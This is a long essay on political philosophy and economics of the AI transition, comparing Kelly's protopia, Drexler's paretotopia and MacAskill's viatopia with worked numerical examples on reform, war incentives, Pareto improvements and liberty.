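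Gaus's argument supports Kelly's caution, but the same model shows that cautious reformers will often get stuck. They can improve their chances by consulting people who see the possibilities differently. Full pedestrianisation may look like a huge leap to a traffic engineer but a small step to a shopkeeper whose street already closes for a market every Saturday. The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) points out that diverse societies see more possibilities but disagree about what they are looking for. A city can also learn by visiting others that already have trams, whereas humanity has no example of a planet that has already been through the AI transition.

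### Whether a comparison needs an ideal

The economist Amartya Sen thought reformers could make society more just without knowing what a perfectly just society would look like. In his lecture *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) argued that nobody has to identify the perfect picture to prefer a Picasso to a Dalí. He compared the United States, where more than 40 million people then had no medical insurance, with the same country after it had solved that problem. Neither is perfectly just, but the second is clearly better. Likewise, Mary Wollstonecraft and others who opposed slavery in the eighteenth century didn't need to cure every other injustice first.

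In his later book *The Idea of Justice*, Sen wrote that identifying a fully just society is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing between policies. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) discusses this passage. Knowing the ideal is not sufficient because an option's resemblance to it is a poor guide to how good the option is. For example, a bicycle without wheels is more like a working bicycle than a pair of shoes is, but the shoes are more useful for getting to work.

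The philosopher A. John Simmons replied that reformers are choosing a route as well as comparing two places to stop. A step that improves matters now may make full justice harder to reach later, and to know whether it will, reformers need some idea of where they are going.

In the transport example, Sen is right that anyone can see 55 is better than 50 without having heard of trams. But if the traffic lights come with a thirty-year contract that forbids the city to remove any road lanes, Simmons is right that the comparison left something out. To notice the problem, the planners only need to know that good arrangements with fewer road lanes exist, not which arrangement is best. A protopian can therefore answer Simmons without adopting a blueprint, but must look further ahead than the next improvement.

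### Problems that hold each other in check

Solving problems one at a time works best when the problems are independent, and can go badly when they aren't. In an ideal market, no firm has a monopoly and every firm pays for the pollution it causes. In their 1956 theory of the second best, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one condition of the ideal can't be met, meeting the others may no longer be best.

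Suppose a monopoly sells 100 tonnes of paint a year at a high price. If the government breaks it up, competing firms will sell 200 tonnes. On average, each extra tonne is worth £200 more to buyers than it costs to make, so they gain £20,000. But each tonne also does £300 of damage to a river, which the firms don't pay for. The extra damage is £30,000, so the country ends up £10,000 worse off because the monopoly is no longer limiting the pollution. If the government had first charged firms for the damage, breaking up the monopoly would have done good, because firms would have made extra paint only where it was worth the harm.

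A protopian who measured only the price of paint would call the reform a success. One who also measured the river's condition would notice the loss, and might bring back the monopoly and wrongly conclude that competition is bad for the country. Testing each reform alone gives misleading results. Testing them in pairs would help, but 20 possible reforms make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three.

The same thing could happen with AI. In a well-run world, every company would test its models carefully before releasing them. If only one company does so, it may fall behind, and people may end up using models from its careless rivals. The theory shows that fixing one more defect won't necessarily help, so planners have to look at how each defect affects the rest. It doesn't show that such a company does more harm than good, or that piecemeal reform usually fails.

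### Steps that nobody can take back

Kelly admits that protopia "only works if the compounding is not interrupted". An asteroid or a nuclear world war could set civilisation back by ages. He hopes that compounding will eventually make up for even terrible wars, but a small yearly risk of complete ruin would cancel the gains. Suppose the world improves by 1 per cent a year but faces a 1 per cent yearly risk of a disaster from which it never recovers. After a century there is a 37 per cent chance that it has survived and is 2.7 times better off, and a 63 per cent chance that it has lost everything, so the expected value is almost exactly what it was at the start.

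Measurement may not reveal a problem in time. Off Newfoundland, better boats and sonar helped fleets catch more cod, and each improvement in the boats benefited the fishing towns. Crews also got better at finding the remaining fish, so catches held up and gave little sign that the cod were becoming scarcer. By the time the Canadian government closed the fishery in 1992, the stock had collapsed. Tens of thousands of people lost their work, and the cod have never returned to their former numbers.

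In the 2014 interview, Kelly said that prohibitions only postpone a technology, and that people learn to steer it by using it. This is reasonable advice for telephones, but not for an engineered virus that spreads easily and kills most of the people it infects, because nobody can learn to steer such a virus by releasing it. Postponing a technology may also be worthwhile. Kelly himself admires the Amish for putting off mobile phones until they had worked out what they wanted them for.

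He is also confident that dystopias don't last. On The Technium, he argued that where law breaks down, the bigger bandits soon impose order on the smaller ones, if only to protect their own income. Yet his example of a real dystopia, the Soviet Union, lasted 69 years. A society that stood still for that long would end up half as well off as one that improved by 1 per cent a year. A dictatorship that used advanced AI to watch the population and replace disloyal officials might last much longer.

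Kelly proposes building institutions, such as asteroid tracking and nuclear monitoring, to prevent catastrophes. This is sensible, but it differs from the procedure he recommends elsewhere, which is to measure harms and then correct them. There has been no nuclear world war whose harms we could measure, so people who want to prevent one have to act on a forecast. They also have to give something up now, which may mean a small loss this year instead of a small gain. A protopian can do this, but needs a way to decide which steps are too dangerous to learn from by trying them.

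### Technology that changes faster than the review

The procedure relies on people being able to measure the effects of a change before the next one arrives. METR tracks the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued through a two-year policy review, time horizons would double about 6.7 times, growing about 100-fold. A one-hour time horizon at the start of the review would become about two and a half working weeks by the end.

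Suppose a government lets hospitals use AI to draft treatment plans and reviews the results after two years. The reviewers might find that the AI saved doctors time and made few mistakes. But they would mostly have studied models the hospitals had already replaced, and the latest ones might be doing work that nobody had thought of when the review began. Lawmakers have already had this problem with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models before the act came into force in August 2024.

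A hundredfold increase in time horizons doesn't mean a hundredfold increase in effects on patients. Hospitals take time to change how they work, and the trend could slow down. Still, Kelly's own estimates of how long it takes to understand a technology suggest the difficulty is worse. In 2014 he thought it would be another generation before people understood what the web was. In 2026 he expects it to take decades to understand the benefits and drawbacks of large language models. If so, many newer models will have replaced each one before people finish measuring its effects.

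Governments could review AI systems more often. If they did so every three months, time horizons would less than double between reviews at METR's rate. Governments could also require reviews when the technology changes instead of on fixed dates, so that a hospital would have to repeat its checks whenever it installed a much more capable model. AI could help with the checks. None of this would make slow harms appear sooner. If children learn less because AI does their homework, their teachers may notice within a term, but the effect on their working lives will take decades to show. To correct such a harm in time, a planner has to slow the change down, try it on fewer people or rely on a prediction.

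### Which problem comes first

MacAskill doubts that protopianism can guide a society when many huge problems arrive at once. In his essay for Forethought, he describes a society that could speed AI up, to cure diseases and create abundance sooner, or slow it down, to gain time for wisdom, security and cooperation. He thinks protopianism either can't help with this choice or may encourage people to pursue short-term gains that make the long term worse.

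Protopianism can help people decide which problems to tackle first. MacAskill treats it as another name for Popper's piecemeal engineering, and Popper told reformers to look for the greatest and most urgent evils and fight those first. MacAskill's own description also has people identifying the *most urgent* near-term problems, which requires ranking them. Emergency doctors use a similar rule, and it works well without a theory of perfect health.

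His second charge is harder to answer. Suppose that slowing AI for two years would delay cures, causing 10 million more deaths, but would also cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by half a percentage point. That lower risk would save 40 million lives in expectation. Someone who fights evils that people are already suffering would speed up, because the patients are dying now and the catastrophe may never happen. Someone who counts a serious danger as an urgent evil would slow down. Popper's rule doesn't settle which of them is right, and Popper would have distrusted a calculation that weighed known deaths against speculative ones.

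Even when we can rank problems, we can't always deal with them one at a time. The emergency doctor can treat the heart attack first and the broken wrist afterwards, but a government can't speed AI up to help the sick and then slow it down for safety if the dangerous systems already exist by then. It has to consider both problems in one decision.

Part of MacAskill's criticism applies less to Kelly than to Popper. MacAskill writes that protopians act without any big-picture view of where society should go, but Kelly wants people to imagine desirable futures and to increase options at every turn. This gives him a general aim, much as Bernstein had one. But the aim isn't enough to decide whether to speed AI up, because curing a disease and avoiding a catastrophe both increase people's options. In the Big Think video, Kelly says that the answer to problems with AI is better AI, not stopping it,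 but this doesn't help someone decide how fast to develop it.

### Who pays for progress

Critics on the left object more to Kelly's calm about the harms of technology than to the size of his steps. González Pascual (2016), in *Sensibilidad protópica y conciencia pregresista en la evolución del capitalismo tardío*, compares Kelly to the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who argued that God had made the best possible world and that its evils were an unavoidable part of the plan. One of Leibniz's examples was the human skull, which had to be made of thin bone and so resisted blows poorly. González Pascual thinks Kelly excuses the harms of technology in the same way, as unavoidable consequences of a greater benefit.

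He adds that this makes protopia a conservative idea. He says protopia leaves out the energy, raw materials and labour that constant innovation uses, and makes radical change look like a threat. He prefers the approach of the Marxist critic Fredric Jameson, who imagined a universal army in which everyone would share property, education and health care as equals.

González Pascual unfairly counts Kelly among the followers of the singularity, the idea that technology will soon transform the world beyond recognition. Kelly complained in 2011 that this idea stops people imagining the future, and in 2026 he wrote that a better world doesn't need a singularity.

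The comparison with Leibniz is harder to dismiss. Kelly writes that "ships create shipwrecks", as if wrecks were an unavoidable part of going to sea. Some were, but many sailors in Plimsoll's day drowned because owners had overloaded their ships. An owner with good insurance could lose a ship without losing money. This arrangement suited the owners, and many of them fought the attempt to change it.

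The story also counts against González Pascual, since the sailors got their load line from an ordinary parliament without a revolution. In Jameson's army, people who depend on their commanders for health care and schooling may find it hard to get rid of them. Cheaper freight could have raised the national average by 1 per cent a year while sailors went on drowning, so a protopian has to record the owners' gains and the sailors' losses separately.

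## Looking for outcomes that nearly everyone prefers

A planner who looked only at average wealth might have approved of the overloaded ships. Paretotopia is a stricter standard because nearly everyone has to gain. Drexler thinks thousandfold growth from advanced AI would make that standard easier to meet.

### Why a larger total makes grabbing less attractive

Suppose two rival states each hold half of all resources, and each values its holdings by their logarithm, a common way of allowing for diminishing returns. Every doubling is then worth the same, so going from £1,000 to £2,000 helps a person as much as going from £1 million to £2 million. If the initial total is 1 unit, a state that starts with 0.5 and ends with *h* gains ln(*h*/0.5), where ln is the natural logarithm.

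Drexler's argument in AI Prospects then runs roughly as follows:

1. If the total stays at 1, one state can gain only what the other loses, so their interests are directly opposed.
2. If the total grows by half, to 1.5, both can gain. But if one takes 90 per cent, the other is left with 0.15, much less than it had before.
3. If the total grows to 1,000, a state left with only 10 per cent has 100 units, or 200 times what it started with.
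4. Trying to take 90 per cent may start a fight, and a state that fights may lose what the growth would have brought it.

To see how much the fourth step matters, suppose a failed grab leaves a state with the 0.5 it started with. Grabbing is then the better choice only if the chance of success multiplied by the gain from a 90 per cent share is greater than the gain from a safe equal share. When the total is 1.5, the chance of success must be greater than 0.41/0.99, or about 41 per cent.

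| Total | Gain from an equal share | Gain from a 90 per cent share | Change for the rival left with 10 per cent | Grabbing pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0 per cent |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 | 41 per cent |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | +5.30 | 92 per cent |

Drexler told a London audience in 2018 that "greed brings risk". If total resources are fixed, a state loses nothing by trying to take everything, provided it can return to its old position if it fails. If the total grows a thousandfold, the state should settle for half unless it is at least 92 per cent sure of winning it all.

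The 92 per cent figure depends heavily on how much a state loses if its grab fails. Suppose a state that fails to grab 90 per cent still gets 10 per cent of the thousand units. Grabbing is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 73 per cent. That threshold would be the same if the total were 1.5 units or a million, because the state is risking only its share, not the total. Abundance therefore deters a grab only if a failed attempt puts the abundance at risk. A war that destroyed the factories and data centres would do that, but a rigged election or a quietly rewritten contract might not.

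### One large decision or many small ones

Drexler admits that logarithms don't fully support his argument. In every row of the table, a 90 per cent share is worth about 0.59 more than an equal one, so the extra value stays the same as the total grows and shrinks only relative to what the state stands to lose.

In a note to the AI Prospects essay, Drexler imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year and is offered a choice either between $100,000 and $200,000 a year or between $100 million and $200 million. The logarithm gives the two doublings equal value, but Drexler thinks most people would care far more about the first. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on people's circumstances when they judge it. To people today, 500 units and 900 units both look like unimaginable wealth.

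But a state that already has its 500 units will judge further gains from that starting point, and going from 500 to 900 may then tempt it as much as going from 0.5 to 0.9 does now. Drexler therefore says his argument requires decision-makers to decide, in effect, on the whole expansion at once, and he warns that a series of small decisions is not the same.

If the total grows by half at each step, it takes about 17 steps to reach 1,000. States that look only one step ahead will find grabbing worthwhile above 41 per cent at every step. Drexler puts normal world growth at around 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, the total would take about 200 years to grow a thousandfold, and a state that looked only one year ahead would risk so little that grabbing would be worthwhile at anything above 6 per cent.

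Governments mostly decide in small steps, such as next year's budget for chips or the terms of one export licence. A paretotopian has to get them to consider the total gains from AI before they start dividing them. This can work, at least when nobody can collect the gains yet. In 1959, twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, and the seven that claimed parts of the continent agreed to set their claims aside when none of them could mine it.

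In his 2018 talk, Drexler called for people outside official channels to draft such agreements in advance. He expected governments to ignore the drafts until AI had visibly discredited their old assumptions, and then to need something ready to adopt. Waiting for that moment is risky because one side may already be well ahead by then.

### Wants that grow with the supply

The argument also works only if most actors value each extra unit less than the last. Suppose a state's utility is linear, so that twice as much is twice as good. After thousandfold growth, an equal share gains it 499.5 units and a 90 per cent share gains it 899.5. Grabbing is then the better bet if its chance of success is above about 56 per cent, and that threshold stays about the same however large the total becomes. A ruler who wanted to build as many temples as possible might have linear utility, as might a philosopher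 who thinks two happy planets are twice as good as one.

Drexler replies that people want only so much of many things, and that more of what they want will be information, such as songs, which one person can use without depriving another. That is probably true of most consumers, but people who seek power aren't typical consumers, and a few of them with boundless aims could do a lot of damage. They might still accept a bargain. For example, someone who wants to build temples and doesn't mind where could leave the Earth to everyone else in exchange for a distant part of space.

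Status is harder to share out. Economists call something a positional good if its value depends on having more or better than other people, like a seat in the front row. If both states care only about their share, growth doesn't benefit either of them, and their choice is the same as in the first row of the table. But most people also care about how much they have in total, so status undermines Drexler's argument only if it matters overwhelmingly. Suppose a state gives equal weight to the logarithm of its holdings and the logarithm of its share. After thousandfold growth, it should still settle for half unless its chance of winning is above 85 per cent. Even if it gives nine-tenths of the weight to its share, the threshold is 54 per cent.

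Drexler would leave the wealth ranking as it is. In his example, the billionaires stay at the top and build starships, while the poorest people have "only" orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy the billionaires, but people who mind being at the bottom would still be there, because growth can't raise everyone's rank.

The French court shows what status competition can look like among people who already have plenty. Collier (2026), in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, describes the duc de Saint-Simon, who lived at Versailles under Louis XIV and spent much of his life on lawsuits about rank. One dispute was over whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. Collier finds the same obsession in the memoirs of Catherine the Great, who was far cleverer and more open-minded than Saint-Simon but also lived at a court where people advanced through gossip and favour. Such disputes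 are much less dangerous than wars over land, which supports Drexler's argument. But Louis XIV had more than any of his courtiers and still spent much of his reign at war, partly for glory.

Drexler concedes that the desire for power over other people "remains problematic". However rich growth makes two neighbours, they can't each have the final say over the other.

### Promises that a stronger state can break

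The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders ever fight. War destroys things, so there should always be some peaceful division that both sides would prefer. He found two reasons they could still fail to agree. They may hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, or they may know which bargain they want but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

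The second problem can lead to war when power is shifting. Suppose states A and B share an income of 100 a year for ten years. A war would cost each of them 50, and the winner would take all the income from then on. This year they are evenly matched, but from next year A will have a 90 per cent chance of winning.

If B attacks now, it can expect 450, which is half of 1,000 minus the war's cost of 50. If it waits, A can give it at most 100 this year. From next year, A needs to offer only what B could get by fighting, which is 10 per cent of the remaining 900, minus 50, or 40. Waiting is therefore worth at most 140, so B attacks, even though an even split would give each state 500. A would gladly promise the even split today, but B knows that A could demand more next year and that B would have to accept.

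Fearon sees some of this in 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have pressed harder there whatever it had promised. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk a war, but did not cause the war by itself.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. If a country could guarantee to share the abundance, its rivals would much prefer this to risking nuclear war. But the first country to build a superintelligence might gain such an advantage that nobody could hold it to any promise. In Drexler's example, a state should settle for half unless it is 92 per cent sure of winning, and an advantage like that might make it 99 per cent sure. The risk of losing everything would then no longer deter the stronger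 side, and the weaker side might strike first.

Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that nobody can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because rivals may have secret capabilities, intelligence reports may be wrong, and no one knows how a conflict between AI systems would turn out. This is a good reason not to start a race, but it is less reassuring to a country whose rival seems to have already won one.

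There are also reasons to doubt that fear of superintelligence would lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction, and that the two leading countries, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either attacking the other's data centres over research that looks harmless. But governments that dismiss the danger could also be unprepared for AI that escapes control, so their complacency is a poor safeguard against war.

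Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. A penalty that is severe today may be trivial to a country that has since become vastly richer, so abundance weakens the deterrent even as it reduces the motive to grab more. Leaders also change, and even sincere ones may become more aggressive once they have overwhelming power. Patell and Guest think it will be hard to reassure rivals who are certain that the United States will get such power. But in practice, rivals will probably be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and what it would do with it. They may also expect any advantage to be temporary. A partial assurance might then be enough to keep them from attacking.

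Some assurances would change what the stronger side can do. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, so that those rivals had less reason to attack. A country with a lead in AI could likewise share computing power as well as wealth, but governments closely guard the sources of their power. In 1939 Finland refused to give up some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more.

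*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes a guarantee that AI won't upset the balance of power from one that it won't threaten other states' sovereignty or nuclear deterrents. The second suits paretotopia better, because a thousandfold expansion is unlikely to leave every country with the same share of power. But any device that makes promises reliable has a drawback. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI agents that can commit to cooperating may also be able to commit to carrying out threats, which would help extortionists.

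When two sides fight over something that seems impossible to divide, the underlying problem may be a lack of trust. If two faiths claim the same hill, they could take turns or draw lots for it, but whoever holds it first might refuse to leave. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems of this kind.

### Whether better defences can replace trust

Drexler doesn't expect abundance to keep the peace on its own. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he writes that it "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". He therefore also proposes that countries use AI to build defensive systems very quickly and on a huge scale, until attacking is pointless. They would check on each other through what he calls structured transparency, which reveals particular facts while protecting other secrets. For example, an automated inspector might report only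 whether a factory was making missiles.

Fearon's work on surprise attacks shows why defence matters. Peace holds only if each side expects to get at least as much from peace as from attacking first. Suppose a state has an 80 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 30 per cent chance if it strikes second, and each side would lose the equivalent of a fifth of the prize by fighting. The state will attack unless it gets at least 60 per cent of the prize, but its rival will attack if the state gets more than 50 per cent, so no division keeps the peace. If better defences change the state's chances to 55 per cent when it strikes first and 45 per cent when it strikes second, any division that gives it between 35 and 65 per cent will keep the peace.

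Abundance helps here too, as long as war would destroy it. If each side would lose two-fifths of the prize by going to war, then even with the original chances, any share between 40 and 70 per cent would be stable. This deterrent would be missing if a cyberattack could disarm the rival and leave everything else intact.

But better defences can also make it safer for a country to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country with good enough defences might strike first without fearing retaliation. According to a discussion of *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, Drexler replies that better verification could let countries build up defences without seeming to prepare an attack. Countries would also have to build them at roughly the same time, and he does call for coordinated deployment. He may be right that all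 this is technically possible, but a plan for paretotopia depends on this verification and coordination at least as much as on the thousandfold growth.

### Checking a claim that everyone gains

Whether a plan makes everyone better off depends on what it is compared with, and AI Prospects compares it with the current state of the world. Suppose that after the thousandfold expansion one state has 999 units and the other has 1. The poorer state has twice what it started with, so by this comparison both have gained. A greedy planner could therefore claim success with this split, though Drexler hopes for a much fairer one, and a future that people *strongly* prefer should give them more than a doubling.

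A plan can also be compared with what would have happened without it. If a plan doubles a region's income by 2040 but incomes would otherwise have tripled, the inhabitants are worse off because of it, even though they are richer than they are now. People can also manipulate the starting point. A company that buys the only well in a village, triples the price of water and later cuts it by a third can truthfully say that its latest change benefited everyone, even though the villagers still pay twice the original price.

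A future that almost everyone prefers could still leave many people worse off. If 99 per cent of the world's people gain, 80 million lose, which is more than the population of France. It also matters who loses, because losses that fall on different people each year are easier to bear than losses that repeatedly hit the same region or trade. AI Prospects gives little help with this, because Drexler's essay sets aside the disruption that great technological change would bring and calls it a moot point whether any realistic future, taken as a whole, is preferable to the present. His argument about incentives can hold despite this omission, but a planner who tells people that almost no one will be worse off has to account for the disruption.

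Planners often respond to concerns about the losers from a change by pointing to compensation. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off. They did not require the winners to pay. Without payment, the change may be good for the economy, but it is not a Pareto improvement.

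In the 1950s the colonial authorities in what are now Zambia and Zimbabwe dammed the Zambezi at Kariba and moved about 57,000 Tonga people off land that the reservoir would flood. The electricity went mainly to copper mines and cities. That electricity was surely worth enough to give the Tonga a better life than they had before, yet many of the resettled villages still had no electricity decades later.

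AI may make such promises harder to enforce. Workers who can strike can put some pressure on the people who owe them money. If machines take over their jobs, they lose this power just when the compensation is due, which is a smaller version of Fearon's problem. They would be safer receiving shares in the machines beforehand than relying on a yearly payment that a later government could cut.

Finally, a planner has to decide who counts as "everyone". People born in 2080 have no present situation to compare with their future one, and the plan may affect which people are born at all, so it makes little sense to ask whether it leaves them better off than today. A planner can still ask whether their lives will be good and whether they will inherit the power to change things. Animals have a present situation, but nobody asks what they prefer. If abundance makes meat so cheap that people eat five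 times as much, every shopper may gain while billions more chickens spend their lives in sheds.

Digital minds, which are on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of challenges, raise a further problem because Paretotopia has no rule for who counts, and the answer may change which plans qualify. If some AI systems can suffer, a future in which they do all the work for contented humans may not be a Pareto improvement. But if every AI counts equally, a company that makes a billion copies of one would give itself a billion supporters.

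### Efficient and miserable

Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. The term describes a situation, while "Pareto improvement" describes a change. An efficient outcome can still be a disaster for most people if the only way to help them is to take something from somebody else.

The two ideas were confused in the comments on MacAskill's essay for Forethought. A reader called Simon suggested that markets might be the best route to a good future after superintelligence. He thought governments would mainly have to prevent monopolies and tax harms such as pollution, because economists had proved that markets without such failures maximise social welfare.

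Toby Ord replied that this is a common misconception about two theorems. According to the first, a market reaches an efficient outcome under ideal conditions. But an outcome can be efficient even if it is wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion. Ord wasn't sure that such an extreme case met Simon's conditions, since people in a market with no failures might end up at least as well off as they are now. But a world in which billions are still as poor as they are today would certainly meet them.

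According to the second theorem, a market can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one, if somebody first redistributes wealth in the right way. Ord pointed out that the redistribution often accounts for most of the benefit. Simon agreed that transfers were important and said that existing institutions for taxing and redistributing might grow along with the economy. That is possible, but those institutions developed when governments needed their citizens to work and fight. A planner who relies on them should have some reason to think they will last once governments no longer need citizens for either.

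### When unanimity conflicts with liberty

Even a change that everyone prefers can restrict someone's freedom. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with even a very small amount of personal liberty.

His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Econlib retells it with two characters, Mr Prude and Mr Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

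| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| **Lewd** | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The proof compares the outcomes two at a time:

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does should be up to Prude. He would rather not, so "nobody" beats "Prude".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does should be up to Lewd. He would rather read it, so "Lewd" beats "nobody".
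3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so "Prude" beats "Lewd".

Each outcome loses to another, so society has no best choice. Sen proved more generally that no rule for choosing can meet three conditions at once: it works whatever people prefer, it follows unanimous preferences, and it gives at least two people each the final say over one pair of outcomes.

The result is hard to avoid by redefining freedom. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* shows that a version of it also applies to Philip Pettit's republican account, which defines freedom as not being under someone else's arbitrary power. Mapping Ignorance describes a later proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict remains even when people can understand the same events in different ways.

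Prude and Lewd could sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Both prefer this to Lewd reading it, which is what will happen if each decides only for himself. But once they had signed, Prude would want to skip the reading and Lewd would want to borrow the book. Nobody in 1970 could have checked whether Prude had read every page, but an AI system that watched both of them all day could, and both would have agreed to it in advance. A planner who looks only for deals that everyone prefers could end up approving a lot of surveillance.

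The problem comes from preferences about other people's lives. One remedy is to use unanimous preference only to choose the general code of rights, and to let people do as they like within it. Prude then leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, though both would have preferred that Prude read it instead. That seems a small drawback if it stops other people's wishes from deciding what someone reads. For paretotopia, this means that when a government says it would gain from a deal, someone should ask whether the deal would improve its own people's lives or give it control over other people's.

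### Better than today and still disappointing

A future could respect everyone's rights and make everyone richer than they are today, yet still waste most of what was possible. *Blahtopias* (Brennan, 2026) is named for worlds that are not horrible dystopias but "just kind of blah". Versailles, as Collier describes it, is one example. In another blahtopia, AI feeds each person an endless stream of video, gambling and outrage, tuned to what that person finds hardest to stop watching. People no longer have to work, so many scroll all day. Everyone sees different things, so people have little to talk about.

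Such a world could leave nobody worse off than now, so comparing it with the present would not reveal the problem. The waste could be enormous if MacAskill is right that the step from today's world to what most people would call a utopia may be tiny compared with the step from there to the best feasible futures.

Brennan's friends were not worried. They said they would choose to learn blacksmithing or quantum physics, and that anyone who wasted the opportunity had only themselves to blame. Brennan replies that these friends are unusually curious and determined, and that everyone else's life matters too. One reader of a draft added that children might grow up with the feed from infancy and never learn there was anything else to do.

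One objection is that most people might really be happiest scrolling. Brennan answers that moralists have agreed for thousands of years that people tend to find meaning in those they love, simple pleasures and satisfying work. In a blahtopia, Brennan argues, the easiest path leads away from all of these. But Brennan, who is trans and polyamorous, admits that moralists have often condemned people for being either, and doesn't want others interfering with a life that Brennan likes. The important question is therefore whether people like their lives when they think about them, which moralists can't answer for them.

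A planner can measure what people prefer by asking them in the evening whether they are glad of how they spent the day. Their answers may differ from what their clicks suggest. If they regret scrolling through online feeds, a government could make the feeds easier to switch off and pay for football pitches and choirs, without banning anything. It would learn less from people who had used the feeds since infancy, because they would have no other kind of day to compare with.

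## Defining a good intermediate state

MacAskill would compare a world of contented scrolling with the best feasible futures, even though nobody can yet describe them.

### A waystation for people who disagree

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill gives the example of a teenager who has little idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep many options open. A utopian parent would choose a career and plan the child's schooling around it. A protopian parent would look at this term's report and try to improve the worst mark. A viatopian parent would ask what the child will need in almost any career, and might insist on more mathematics even though the worst mark was in French.

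Politicians sometimes plan this way. By 1993 the African National Congress and South Africa's white minority government had agreed to hold an election in which people of every race could vote, but they had not agreed on a permanent constitution. The negotiators wrote an interim one, and the parliament that voters elected in 1994 wrote its replacement. The replacement had to respect 34 principles the negotiators had settled in advance, including regular multi-party elections. The Constitutional Court sent the first version back before approving a revised one in December 1996.

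### Goods that help whatever people want

MacAskill describes his waystation by borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth, that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests there are also *societal primary goods*, which would help a society whatever future its people aimed for. His examples are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

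A society could have all of these and still waste its chances, so he adds some conditions that would help it steer:

- A wide variety of futures remain possible.
- People are able and motivated to reflect on their values.
- Public deliberation lets better arguments win over time.
- Decision-making helps people achieve what they value as fully as possible.
- The arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

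MacAskill calls the list provisional. Its items are also less neutral than they look. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods help with some ways of life more than others. Wealth and opportunity are more useful to someone with private ambitions than to someone whose ideal is a close religious community. New technology would help a society that wanted to settle other planets more than one that wanted to live like the Amish. The goods can also conflict, since the knowledge that cures diseases can help someone design new ones.

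Simon, the reader who suggested markets as a route to viatopia, also asked when viatopian advice would differ from protopian advice. Both viatopians and protopians want wealth, science and peace, but their advice could differ when a society can get more of these goods by giving up some control over its future. Suppose a company offers to cure several cancers two years sooner if the government gives it permanent control of every hospital. A protopian who looked only at next year's deaths would accept, while a viatopian would want a contract that voters could end. A careful protopian would want that too, because protopianism relies on being able to correct mistakes.

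In his notes, MacAskill mentions a more definite candidate for a viatopia. Robert Nozick imagined a "meta-utopia" in which many communities try out different ideals, anyone can leave, and no community can impose its ideal on another. MacAskill has proposed something similar, hoping that people's free choices would lead the best societies to win out. That depends on what attracts people, which might be the lowest taxes and the most absorbing video feeds. If digital minds did all the work in such a community and couldn't leave, the human newcomers might never notice anything wrong.

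### Half the value of the best feasible future

In a note to the newsletter version of the Forethought essay, MacAskill defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least 50 per cent of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, or roughly the best of 10,000 equally likely futures. The probabilities are those a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would give.

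*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in *Better Futures*, provides a scale for these values. In it, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. They use gambles to measure the futures in between. If a future is as good as a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction, it is worth 0.6. A future worse than extinction has a negative value.

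Here is how the definition applies to four imaginary societies.

| Society | What could happen | Expected value | At least 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promising** | 60 per cent chance of 1, 40 per cent chance of 0.1 | 0.64 | Yes |
| **Not quite promising enough** | 45 per cent chance of 1, 55 per cent chance of 0.05 | 0.48 | No |
| **Promising but dangerous** | 70 per cent chance of 1, 30 per cent chance of −1 | 0.40 | No |
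| **Decent and unchangeable** | 0.6 for certain, permanently | 0.60 | Yes |

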